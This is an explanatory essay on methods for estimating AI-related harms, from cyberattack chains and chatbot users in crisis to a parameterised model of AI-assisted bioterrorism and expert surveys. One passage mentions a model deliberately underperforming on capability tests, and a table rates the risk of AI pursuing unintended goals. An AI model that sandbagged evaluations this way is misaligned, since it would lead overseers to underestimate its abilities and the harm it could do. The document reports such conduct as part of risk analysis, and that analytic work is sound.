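Suppose half the attempts come from skilled groups and half from beginners. Skilled groups succeed 30% of the time at the foothold and 75% at each of the next two stages, while beginners succeed 10%, 25% and 25% of the time. Both groups do equally well at the last two stages. An analyst who tests both groups on every stage separately will find averages of 20%, 50% and 50% for the first three. Multiplying these by the rates for the last two stages, as if all the stages were independent, gives 1% for the whole chain.

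The skilled groups complete the chain 3.375% of the time and the beginners 0.125%. The average is 1.75%, so the expected loss is $350 million rather than $200 million. Most of the attackers who get past the first stage are skilled, so the correct success rates for the second and third stages are 62.5% and 70%.

For alternative routes, a shared cause has the opposite effect. If the companies with gullible employees are the same ones that neglect their software, a second route gives attackers few new victims. If the overlap were complete, the chance of a foothold would be 12% instead of 20%.

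Murray and colleagues partly address this problem by asking for conditional probabilities. They combine the results in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which others. The network can include a shared cause, such as the attackers' skill, as a separate variable. They expect that easier attacks would attract more people, but they do not model the link between the probability of success and the number of attackers.

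They also note that if testers fail to draw out a model's full abilities, or the model deliberately underperforms, every probability that depends on those tests will be too low. They expect the possibility of this shared error to matter more than any other input, once analysts include it.

### Why analysts simulate instead of multiplying best guesses

Because nobody knows these inputs exactly, SaferAI asks each expert for a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. Multiplying the best guesses alone would be simpler but usually misleading.

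Suppose that a year could bring 10, 20 or 90 successful attacks, and that the average loss per attack could be $1 million, $2 million or $9 million. All the values are equally likely, and the two quantities are independent. The medians are 20 attacks and $2 million, which multiply to $40 million. But there are nine equally likely combinations, with these losses in millions of dollars:

10, 20, 20, 40, 90, 90, 180, 180, 810

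The nine combinations have a median of $90 million and a mean of $160 million. Multiplying the medians gives neither figure. It does give the median for some distributions, but an analyst can't assume that it will. Multiplying the means gives the correct mean here, but only because the two quantities are independent. More than half of the $160 million comes from the single worst combination, which the $40 million figure leaves out.

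A Monte Carlo simulation does the same for inputs with too many combinations to list. A computer draws a value for each input from a distribution fitted to an expert's answers, puts the values through the formula and records the result, often thousands of times. The analyst can then read off the median, the mean, or the probability that losses exceed a given sum. In each run, SaferAI draws all the values from distributions fitted to the same expert's answers. This keeps one person's opinions together, which matters because an expert who thinks attackers are good at one stage may well think they are good at the next.

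SaferAI uses beta distributions for probabilities. For quantities such as losses it uses a related shape called PERT, whose mean depends on the minimum *a*, the most likely value *m* and the maximum *b*:

mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

If an input has a minimum of $1 million, a most likely value of $2 million and a maximum of $9 million, its mean is $3 million. So even for one input, the most likely value can be well below the mean.

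SaferAI's simulation accounts for the experts' uncertainty about their estimates, but not for chance in whether an attack happens in a given year. Suppose the experts all agreed that an attack had a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $10 billion. Every run would return the average annual loss of $100 million, even though the actual loss in any year would be either zero or $10 billion. Murray and colleagues mention a two-level simulation that would separate the experts' uncertainty from chance, but they left it out to keep the method simple. They acknowledge that their estimates are probably too low for harms where a few extreme events cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling those harms separately.

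### Revising the estimate

Such an estimate goes out of date as models and defences change. Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian statistics, which treats an expert's probability as a degree of belief and revises it when evidence arrives. For example, an analyst might describe the probability of gaining the foothold with a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 8. Its mean is 2/(2 + 8), or 20%, and it carries the weight of about ten trials. Attackers using a new model then get in six times out of ten in a realistic exercise. The analyst adds the six successes to the 2 and the four failures to the 8, so the mean rises to 8/20, or 40%, and the expected loss in the ransom example doubles.

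Evidence from real attacks is harder to use. If a risk model predicts ten times more damage and nobody sees an increase, Murray and colleagues would count this as significant evidence against the model. But AI models and criminals' habits change at the same time, so it is hard to attribute a trend to one level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before trials that compare people working with and without AI, then check them against the results.

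*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes software that would continually update risk estimates while an AI system is running. The software would predict how the system will interact with its surroundings, treat departures from its predictions as signs of hidden problems in the system's data, hardware or model, and restrict the component that seems to be at fault. Revising a scenario estimate is a different task, because the software needs a deployed system to observe, while an estimate of harm without safeguards usually concerns a release that never takes place. The software also infers risk from the system's behaviour without observing the harm itself, and the three components it considers do not include the number of attackers or their victims' defences. At most, an operator could treat its warnings as a reason to redo the scenario estimate.

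### Harms outside the chain

SaferAI's OR rule assigns zero probability to any route the analysts did not think of. A "leak" term is usually added to allow for unlisted routes, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. In the ransom example, an unlisted route that worked 5% of the time would raise the chance of a foothold from 20% to 24% and the yearly loss from $200 million to $240 million.

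Whole scenarios can be missing too. SaferAI favours scenarios based on kinds of attack that have happened before. Murray and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that their estimates cover only the next twelve months, when new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the total. This argument works better for the number of attacks than for the damage, since one unprecedented attack could do more damage than all the familiar ones combined.

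*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) tries to cover more risks by starting from the AI system instead of from past attacks. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely a sequence of failures is to damage a reactor's core. The method has to change for AI because an engineer can list the parts of a power grid and their failure rates, but nobody can do this for a neural network. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never considered. Assessors therefore examine what the system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and trace how each could lead to harm. Their search includes harms from incompetence, such as a system failing at a job people rely on, which a method built around attackers would miss.

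The probability formula in this approach, as Touzet and colleagues summarise it, has only three factors:

*P*(harmful scenario) = *P*(capability exists) × *P*(misuse, if it exists) × *P*(harm, if misused)

Assessors choose a broad band for likelihood and another for severity, which runs from marginal to globally catastrophic. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that orders of magnitude are the right level of precision where historical data are scarce. The bands also show how uncertain an estimate is. If the model certainly has the capability, the probability of misuse is between 1 in 10 and 1, and the probability of harm after misuse is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, then the overall probability of harm is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100.

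Bands also hide changes that would matter to a company. Model B tripled the ransom losses from $200 million to $610 million, but both figures are of the same order of magnitude. The three-factor formula would not show the change either, because at least one of 10,000 attempts is practically certain to succeed with or without AI. SaferAI's method is better for frequent harms with good records, while bands better reflect the uncertainty in estimates of rare harms.

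Neither method helps much with a catastrophe that nobody has described. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) borrows an approach from terrorism insurance, in which the US government gives insurers a detailed story about an attack that has never happened and asks what it would cost them. The paper proposes doing this regularly for AI. One group writes a story about a catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters estimates how often it would happen and how much it would cost. An agency adds the results to its running estimate of the risk, publishes them and commissions another story.

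If a described catastrophe would occur λ times a year on average and cost ξ each time, it adds λξ to the expected yearly loss. An analyst who does not speculate might still think of it, with probability π. On average, that analyst's estimate differs from the underwriters' by

(π − 1) × λ × ξ

For a $40 billion catastrophe expected once in 200 years, λξ is $200 million a year. An analyst with a 25% chance of thinking of it would, on average, come out $150 million below the underwriters' figure. But that figure may itself be wrong. If the underwriters overestimate the risk, an analyst who never heard the scenario may be closer to the truth, as Carpenter and colleagues recognise. This is one reason they separate writing scenarios from estimating their risk, since underwriters who did not write a scenario are freer to say that it would almost never happen. Even so, there is no actual catastrophe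 to check the underwriters' figures against, and only mathematical analysis supports the proposal so far.

Dark speculation covers sudden losses and excludes slow-changing risks by design. SaferAI makes no claim about labour-market disruption or other harms that spread gradually through society. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) includes some gradual harms because it does not attempt to quantify them. Chin describes six risks, including gradual loss of control and geopolitical conflict, and draws a flowchart from hazard to harm for an example of each. He also classifies every risk along seven dimensions, including whether someone intends the harm, whether it involves one AI system or several interacting ones, and whether it develops linearly or through feedback loops. Another dimension separates direct effects from indirect ones, such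 as political instability after mass unemployment.

Some of Chin's labels are debatable. He classifies the reach of CBRN attacks as "internalized", his term for harm that falls mostly on those directly involved, which doesn't fit the victims of a biological weapon. But his dimensions help show where SaferAI's formula applies. It suits a deliberate attack whose stages happen in order. Political instability after mass unemployment has no attacker and no attempts to count. It may also cause more unemployment, in which case the probability of an early stage depends on what happens later. A government can use Chin's flowcharts to see where it might intervene in such a process, but not to estimate how much harm the intervention would prevent.

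## Who and what would be exposed, and what makes them vulnerable?

The damage from a model's abilities depends on which people and organisations it reaches. The same phishing email does nothing to a company that never receives it, disrupts a company with good backups for an afternoon, and may bankrupt one without them. Disaster researchers account for such differences by dividing risk into three parts. The hazard is the source of danger, exposure is the people and things it can reach, and vulnerability is how badly they would suffer if it did. When a river floods, the houses on the flood plain are exposed, and those with basement bedrooms are more vulnerable than those on stilts.

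Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, made an early attempt to apply this division to AI:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Each factor can be reduced separately. The owner of a chemical plant can use less dangerous chemicals, build far from towns, or give the workers protective clothing. The equation shows that harm requires all three factors, and that reducing one matters more when the other two are large. It is not meant for calculation. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that the "×" merely indicates interaction, and the severity of a hazard has no unit to multiply.

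They also give a longer version, which divides the result by the ability to cope with or recover from an accident. They write that if people lost control of a powerful AI system, the ability to cope might be zero and the risk limitless. Taken literally, this version has the same flaw as Kaplan and Garrick's division by safeguards, since it would make a one-in-a-trillion chance of such an event as bad as a near certainty. It is more useful as a reminder that people cannot recover from some losses.

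Analysts also disagree about whose vulnerability they mean. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, define it as an internal weakness of the AI system, so a chatbot that users can easily trick is vulnerable. Disaster researchers would look at the people who use the chatbot. The difference matters for an estimate without safeguards because removing a filter changes the model but not how vulnerable its users are. Xia and colleagues examined 16 risk assessment frameworks from governments, companies and non-profit organisations and found that none specified which of these factors it covered.

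### Adding the response

*AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) adapts a more detailed scheme from climate research for the European Union's AI Act, then still in draft. The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from unacceptable to minimal, mainly by area of use. Novelli and colleagues object that the same system can be dangerous in one setting and fairly harmless in another. They want assessors to build a scenario for the actual setting and examine four "determinants" of risk: hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. Response means existing measures to counter the risk, such as data-protection law.

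Each determinant has its own causes, or "drivers", which can interact in three ways:

- Aggregate drivers arise separately and each add to the risk, such as biased data and a supervisor's mistake.
- Compounding drivers have a particular effect in combination. Unrepresentative data do more damage in a model that has learned its training examples too closely.
- Cascading drivers set one another off. A model that nobody can interpret becomes unpredictable, and then hard to manage.

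Whole risks can also interact. In one example, a system for diagnosing skin cancer makes mistakes because its algorithm is biased, and outdated liability law leaves it unclear who is responsible. The combination leaves the patient worse off than either problem would alone.

Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, apply the four determinants to software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. The hazards include an opaque model and poor training data. Legal principles such as equality and the right to a defence are exposed, and the vulnerable are people whose ethnicity, poverty or lack of education makes a bad score more likely to hurt them. They derive the likelihood of harm from hazard and response, and its severity from hazard, exposure and vulnerability. But severity should also depend on response, since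 hospital backups, for example, greatly reduce the damage from an attack even though they don't make one less likely.

Novelli and colleagues distinguish intrinsic risk from the net risk that remains after the response. These resemble pre-mitigation and residual risk, but "response" includes laws and public institutions as well as a company's own filters. An analyst who removes all of it therefore estimates the far-fetched case in which society's protections are gone too.

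The second half of their method asks whether the legal restrictions on a system are proportionate. It uses a ratio:

*W* = (*I* × *W*ₓ) / (*C* × *W*ᵧ)

Here *I* is how much the restrictions interfere with the system's purpose, such as public safety, and *C* is how important it is in this scenario to protect a competing right, such as privacy. *W*ₓ and *W*ᵧ are the general weights of the two values. Novelli and colleagues suggest that a result between 1 and 4 is acceptable, and that a system with a result outside that range should be put in a different risk category. In one of their examples, (16 × 4) / (8 × 2) = 4, which is just acceptable. The precision is a little deceptive, because they propose scores of 1, 2, 4 and 16, which don't include the 8 in their own example, and they accept that nobody can fix binding values for fundamental rights. The ratio may help a regulator explain a decision,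 but it does not estimate how many people a system would harm.

### Chatbot users in crisis

For one vulnerable group, there are unusually direct figures on exposure. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Storyboard18's *Over a million ChatGPT users discuss suicide weekly, says OpenAI* (2025). Multiplying gives:

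0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people a week

0.0007 × 800 million = 560,000 people a week

Some people are in both groups, so adding the two numbers would count them twice. More recently, *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, a Digital Trends article relaying an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, put the number of weekly users above 900 million. If the shares have not changed, the groups would now be about 1.35 million and 630,000 people. But the shares are a year old, and OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its methods and its users' behaviour changed.

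Even the original figures are rough, because signs this rare are hard to count. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where an accurate test can still flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its detector wrongly flagged one in 2,000 unaffected users, about 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. The detector also misses some people, which would push the true number up. The yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people were counted every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week.

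To turn this into an estimate of harm, an analyst next needs the rate of bad replies with and without safeguards. OpenAI says that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm by about 65%, but it doesn't give the starting rate. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, the updated model met the standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. In the October 2026 report, the figures for long simulated conversations about self-harm are 99% for newer models and 86% for an earlier one. All these results are OpenAI's own, and it cautions in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* that error rates on its hard tests do not represent average traffic.

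More importantly, the older models in these comparisons also had safeguards. OpenAI had already trained them to direct people to crisis helplines, so their failure rates of 23% and 14% are not those of an unprotected model. Finding that rate would require testing a version without this training or the other protections OpenAI describes, such as sending sensitive conversations to safer models.

The analyst also needs to know how a reply affects the person who reads it, but there is very little evidence on this. The Wall Street Journal linked at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations, although other models were implicated in some of the cases. Digital Trends notes that such links do not establish that the chatbot caused the events. At an annual rate of 10 suicides per 100,000 people, there would be 80,000 suicides a year among 800 million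 people whatever software they used, and many of those who died might have talked to a chatbot beforehand. A count of known cases therefore can't establish or rule out a large effect.

Finally, the estimate depends on what would have happened without the chatbot. One person might have called a friend, and another might have talked to nobody. A good reply may also prevent harm. In an invented example, 20% of the 1.2 million people would get a bad reply from an unprotected model and 5% from a protected one. Compared with having no chatbot, each bad reply adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a medical emergency, and each good reply removes a 1 in 50,000 chance.

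| | Emergencies caused per week | Emergencies prevented per week | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 24 | 19.2 | +4.8 |
| With safeguards | 6 | 22.8 | −16.8 |

On these numbers, the unprotected chatbot does slightly more harm than good, and the protected one is clearly beneficial. If good replies had no effect, the unprotected chatbot would cause a net 24 emergencies a week and the protected one 6. The safeguards are worth having in both cases, but whether a protected chatbot helps or harms people in crisis depends on the effect of good replies, which OpenAI's figures don't estimate.

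The calculation also treats everyone as equally vulnerable, which is probably wrong. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes efforts to stop safeguards breaking down in long conversations, and the people who talk to a chatbot for hours may well be the most isolated. Suppose that 90% of people in crisis have short conversations and get a bad reply 2% of the time, while the other 10% have long conversations, get a bad reply 20% of the time, and are harmed five times as much by it. Averaged over everyone, the rate of bad replies is 3.8%, and the harm a bad reply would do is 1.4 times that in a short conversation. Multiplying these averages gives less than half of the true harm, because bad replies are more common among the people they hurt most. This is a practical reason to read the "×" in the risk equation as a sign that its terms interact.

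Averages can mislead in the same way for teenagers. In October 2026, OpenAI said that teenagers used ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average, and that fewer than 2% talked to it for more than three hours straight (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*). That small group may account for much of the risk. OpenAI's version for teenagers can alert parents, which helps a family cope, but only if the alert arrives. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, tested more than a dozen accounts and found that alerts about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after parents link their accounts, and that much of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media answered that it had linked some accounts for long enough, and that none produced a timely alert.

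### Many customers, one supplier

People in crisis are mostly exposed one at a time, but organisations that rely on the same AI supplier are exposed together, which can make each of them more vulnerable.

Suppose that 1,000 companies each depend on an AI system that has a 1% chance per year of failing for a day. A company that gets outside help loses $10,000, and one that doesn't loses $1 million. There are enough engineers to help 50 companies at once. If every company has a different supplier and the failures are independent, about ten companies fail in an average year, on different days, and they all get help. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. If all 1,000 use the same supplier, the average number of failures is still ten a year, but they now happen all at once or not at all:

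0.01 × (50 × $10,000 + 950 × $1,000,000) ≈ $9.5 million

The hazard is no more likely to strike each company than before, but the loss is 95 times larger because most of the victims can no longer get help. In this example, the shared supplier would have to fail 95 times less often than the small ones to make up the difference, even if it has better engineers and can repair a fault for every customer at once.

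The damage can also spread to people who never chose the supplier. A clinic that uses no AI may send its bills through a company that does, and its patients may never have heard of either firm. Novelli and colleagues describe a similar cascade among rights, in which a system that restricts access to education then threatens equality and democratic legitimacy. A computer worm exposes more machines as it copies itself from one to another. Estimating such effects requires knowing who depends on whom, and complete records of that are rare.

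### When society adapts

Exposure and vulnerability also change after a release, as people learn to protect themselves. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent. It distinguishes between measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects.

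A fraudster might clone a director's voice, phone the accounts department and persuade a clerk to transfer money abroad, where it disappears. If the company requires clerks to call the director back on a known number, the fraud usually fails before any money is sent. If the bank holds large transfers for a day, the company may recover the money even when the clerk is fooled. These measures limit the harm even though the model can imitate the voice as well as before.

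An estimate based on people's vulnerability on the day of release would miss the precautions they take later. Suppose fraud costs $10 million in the first month, and new precautions reduce the monthly loss by $1 million each month after that. The losses over the year are then 10 + 9 + … + 1 = $55 million, while an analyst who assumed no adaptation would predict $120 million. A full estimate would add the cost of the precautions to the losses.

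Relying on adaptation for every kind of harm would be unwise. It works best when the damage comes from many small incidents, because later victims can learn from earlier ones, which isn't possible in a sudden catastrophe. Fraudsters also adapt, and the people least able to take precautions are often those who were most vulnerable to begin with. Saeri and colleagues nevertheless include societal adaptation, deployment restrictions and development pauses among the possible approaches to a catastrophic risk that nobody can effectively mitigate.

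### The judgement of 272 experts

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is the broadest attempt to find out who is vulnerable to AI risks. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, government and civil society. Each had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. They first answered in September 2025, revision rounds followed in October and November, and 214 experts completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 of them rated each risk.

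The panel rated vulnerability on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Saeri and colleagues defined vulnerability as exposure plus sensitivity. Exposure was how far an actor's people, operations and assets interact with AI systems or depend on them, and sensitivity was how much the actor would be harmed if the hazard occurred. A high rating could therefore mean high exposure, high sensitivity, or both, so the ratings are hard to use in a calculation that needs the two separately.

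The panel judged AI users and "affected stakeholders" the most vulnerable of seven kinds of actor, with median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all of the 24 risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, defines affected stakeholders as those indirectly affected by AI decisions or outputs. Developers mostly received a 3 or 4. Companies that provide computing power or data received a 2 for most risks, although the panel thought them more vulnerable to environmental harm and attacks. The panel assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. A company deciding on a release may therefore bear only a small part of the harm it is estimating.

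The experts reached consensus on 81% of the median ratings of 5 (extreme vulnerability) but only 14% of the median ratings of 3 (moderate vulnerability). Consensus required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to equal it. The first condition is easier to meet for a median of 3, where three of the five possible answers qualify, than for a median of 5, where only two do, so the disagreement about moderate vulnerability is probably real.

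Among 14 sectors, the panel rated information, finance and national security the most vulnerable. Information, which includes broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing, scored highly for disinformation and loss of privacy. Finance scored highly for fraud, attacks on AI systems and failures of those systems. Health care received a median of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. Hotels and restaurants, farming and manufacturing, and the arts scored lower, at 2 or 3. The categories are broad, which may hide some weak points. For example, MIT's definitions put utilities in the same sector as shops and warehouses, so the sector's median rating may be a poor guide to a power company's vulnerability.

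To estimate severity, each expert distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. They did this for business as usual and for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophic outcome for some of the risks.

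| Kind of risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI that pursues unintended goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

With pragmatic mitigations, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%, and all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

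Business as usual keeps the protections of 2025, so neither column describes AI without safeguards. The difference between the columns is the panel's view of what *additional* measures would achieve. The figures would presumably be higher without today's protections, but the experts were not asked how much higher. The second scenario is also vague, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept its description short, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

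The word "catastrophic" also covers outcomes as different as a million deaths and a $100 billion loss. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. A risk that costs $10 billion a year would total $50 billion over five years without getting any worse, and would reach the new threshold if its yearly cost doubled. A 10% chance of a catastrophe in this sense is much less surprising than a 10% chance of a million deaths.

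Combining the 24 probabilities as if the risks were separate would also be wrong, because Saeri and colleagues expect catastrophes to be correlated and some of the categories overlap by design. For example, an AI system that helps to make a biological weapon could belong in either of the first two rows. If the 18 risks at or above 10% were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the risks overlapped completely, it would be about 22%, the highest single figure. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the joint probability.

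The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who may worry about it more than other experts do, and 79% were from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the probability of catastrophic AI outcomes by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they were using a far stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, so their estimates are hard to compare with the panel's.

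The severity scale also measures harm to some victims better than harm to others. The experts ranked overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, only twentieth by severity, but it ranked eighth when they named the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been weighing concerns the scale did not fully capture. Mental health is not one of the scale's ten areas of harm, so it would be easy to overlook the people in the ChatGPT example.

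## How much harm might biological misuse add?

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) gives a detailed estimate for one narrow danger, that a person acting alone or with up to four others deliberately starts an epidemic. He estimates that if AI systems acquired two particular abilities and nobody added safeguards, the yearly probability of this happening would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Nobody has ever carried out such an attack, so these figures depend heavily on judgement.

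Righetti defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a contagious disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He leaves out states, larger terrorist groups and agents that do not spread from person to person, such as anthrax, so his result is closer to a lower bound on the biological risk from such an AI than to the total. He assumes that AI companies do nothing to reduce the risk, but that policing, public health services and the patchy checks by synthetic DNA sellers stay as they were in 2025.

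### Six parameters

The model multiplies six numbers:

expected deaths per year = *A* × *L* × *O* × *R* × *E* × *D*

- *A* is the number of people with enough education and money to try.
- *L* is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory.
- *O* is the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, including detection by the police.
- *R* is the share who would seriously try in a given year.
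- *E* is the probability that an attack grows into an epidemic.
- *D* is the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a first degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and others who could afford the equipment.

He defines each of the two AI abilities by a test. In the first, a randomised trial, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of STEM graduates who can make a virus about as complex as influenza within three months. In the second, AI helps such graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges scores at 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5. The table gives his central values with and without these abilities. The last two rows are products of the rows above.

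| | Biology doctorates | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (*A*) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success (*L*), baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Laboratory success (*L*), with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Practical success (*O*) | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try each year (*R*), baseline | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try each year (*R*), with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |
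| **Attacks per year, baseline** | **0.0060** | **0.0020** | **0.0007** |
| **Attacks per year, with AI** | **0.012** | **0.044** | **0.013** |

Righetti puts *E* at 20% and *D* at 2.5 million deaths, with or without AI. He also leaves *O* unchanged, even though one of the two abilities is help with these obstacles. He reasons that the few graduates who can make a virus today are unusually capable and would also be good at the practical side. With AI, less capable people would get that far too, and he assumes that their lower ability roughly cancels out the help they get.

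In Righetti's simulations, the number of people able to carry out an attack grows eleven-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the probability of an epidemic grows only seven-fold, because most of the people who gain the ability are less likely to try. He thinks people with biology doctorates are ten times as likely to try as STEM graduates, partly because they know more about what is possible. In the table, they account for about 70% of the baseline attacks, but for less than a fifth once AI has helped everyone else.

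Righetti doubles *R* for the two less expert groups because more people might attempt an attack if they expected it to work. No test of an AI model could check this assumption, and it accounts for nearly half of the increase. Without the doubling, the values in the table give a yearly probability of about 0.8% with AI instead of 1.4%. He also varied the parameters for STEM graduates one at a time. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if their laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if their rate of attempts rises to one per million. With both changes, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

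Righetti also considers a third ability, helping to identify a more dangerous pathogen. This raises *E* to 30%, *D* to 10 million, and expected deaths to about 52,000 a year. The yearly probability increases only slightly, from 1.05% to 1.3%, so nearly all the extra harm comes from a more severe epidemic.

### A misleading label and some missing deaths

Righetti's report defines *O* inconsistently, which matters to anyone rerunning the model. The summary table labels it as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", which would mean that two-thirds of people with biology doctorates fail. The body of the report defines it as the share who succeed, and explains that people with doctorates get the higher value because they have more plausible reasons for their purchases. The table's label is therefore the wrong way round. Taking it literally would hardly affect the baseline but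 would raise the probability with AI from 1.4% to 2.4%. The report also gives inconsistent values for less expert attackers, with 33% in the summary, 26% in later tables and 50% in the text.

Multiplying the values in the table does not exactly reproduce the published results either. It gives probabilities of 0.17% and 1.4%, compared with the published 0.15% and 1.05%. The gap is wider for deaths, at about 4,300 and 34,000 a year compared with the published 2,000 and 14,000.

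Rounding and the inconsistent values explain some of this, but the main reason is probably that the published figures are medians from a Monte Carlo simulation with skewed inputs. For example, his 90% interval for deaths per epidemic, the range he thinks is 90% likely to contain the true value, runs from 100,000 to 10 million. He uses a lognormal curve for this input, a common skewed shape, which with that interval has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million. His figure of 2.5 million is close to the mean, so most runs of the simulation use a much lower death toll.

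This matters because expected harm is a mean. If the simulated totals are also roughly lognormal, their means would be about four times their medians, or around 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and nearly 60,000 with AI. These means are very rough because they depend on the most extreme epidemics, for which the evidence is weakest. But "14,000 expected deaths" is probably much too low as an average over all the possibilities.

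To express the harm in money, Righetti multiplies the 12,000 additional deaths by $8.75 million, a value per life based on US government guidance and adjusted for inflation:

12,000 × $8.75 million = $105 billion

He rounds this to $100 billion a year and compares it with OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The value per life is a moral and political choice, and he accepts that other values are defensible. At $3 million per life, an alternative he considers better suited to a worldwide estimate, the same deaths come to $36 billion. Neither figure includes the economic damage of an epidemic, which he estimates at about another $570,000 per death.

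### Eleven reviewers

In March and April 2025, six specialists and five "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed a draft and entered their own numbers. Each also gave an overall estimate, which could differ from the model's result. The table shows the medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | Yearly probability, baseline | Yearly probability, with AI | Deaths per year, baseline | Deaths per year, with AI |
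|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| All reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |
| Specialists only | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

Righetti describes the reviewers' figures as mostly matching his own, if somewhat lower. That is fair for the intervals, which are enormous, but less so for the difference that AI makes. Subtracting the medians gives 12,000 additional deaths for Righetti, 6,000 for all the reviewers and only 2,000 for the specialists. At $8.75 million per life, the specialists' 2,000 would be worth $17.5 billion. (Medians do not subtract neatly, so this is only a rough comparison.)

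Righetti's baseline could be as high as 1.4%, which is above his central estimate with AI. This overlap between the intervals does not mean that AI might make no difference, because the two estimates share most of their uncertain inputs. If more people want to start epidemics than he thinks, for example, both probabilities are too low. The ratio between them is therefore less uncertain than either probability, although it still depends on how much AI would help in the laboratory and whether it would attract more attackers.

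The reviewers are a weak independent check because they had read Righetti's reasoning before they gave their own figures. He acknowledges that this may have anchored them.

### The survey of 68 forecasters

A larger group gave its forecasts without seeing Righetti's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI reached various levels of ability.

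The median expert put the baseline at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a written test about problems in laboratory work. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers. The survey asks about a death toll ten times Righetti's, which should make its probabilities lower. But it counts any human-caused epidemic, while Righetti counts only deliberate attacks by lone actors. He suggests that laboratory accidents may explain part of the gap between his baseline and the survey's.

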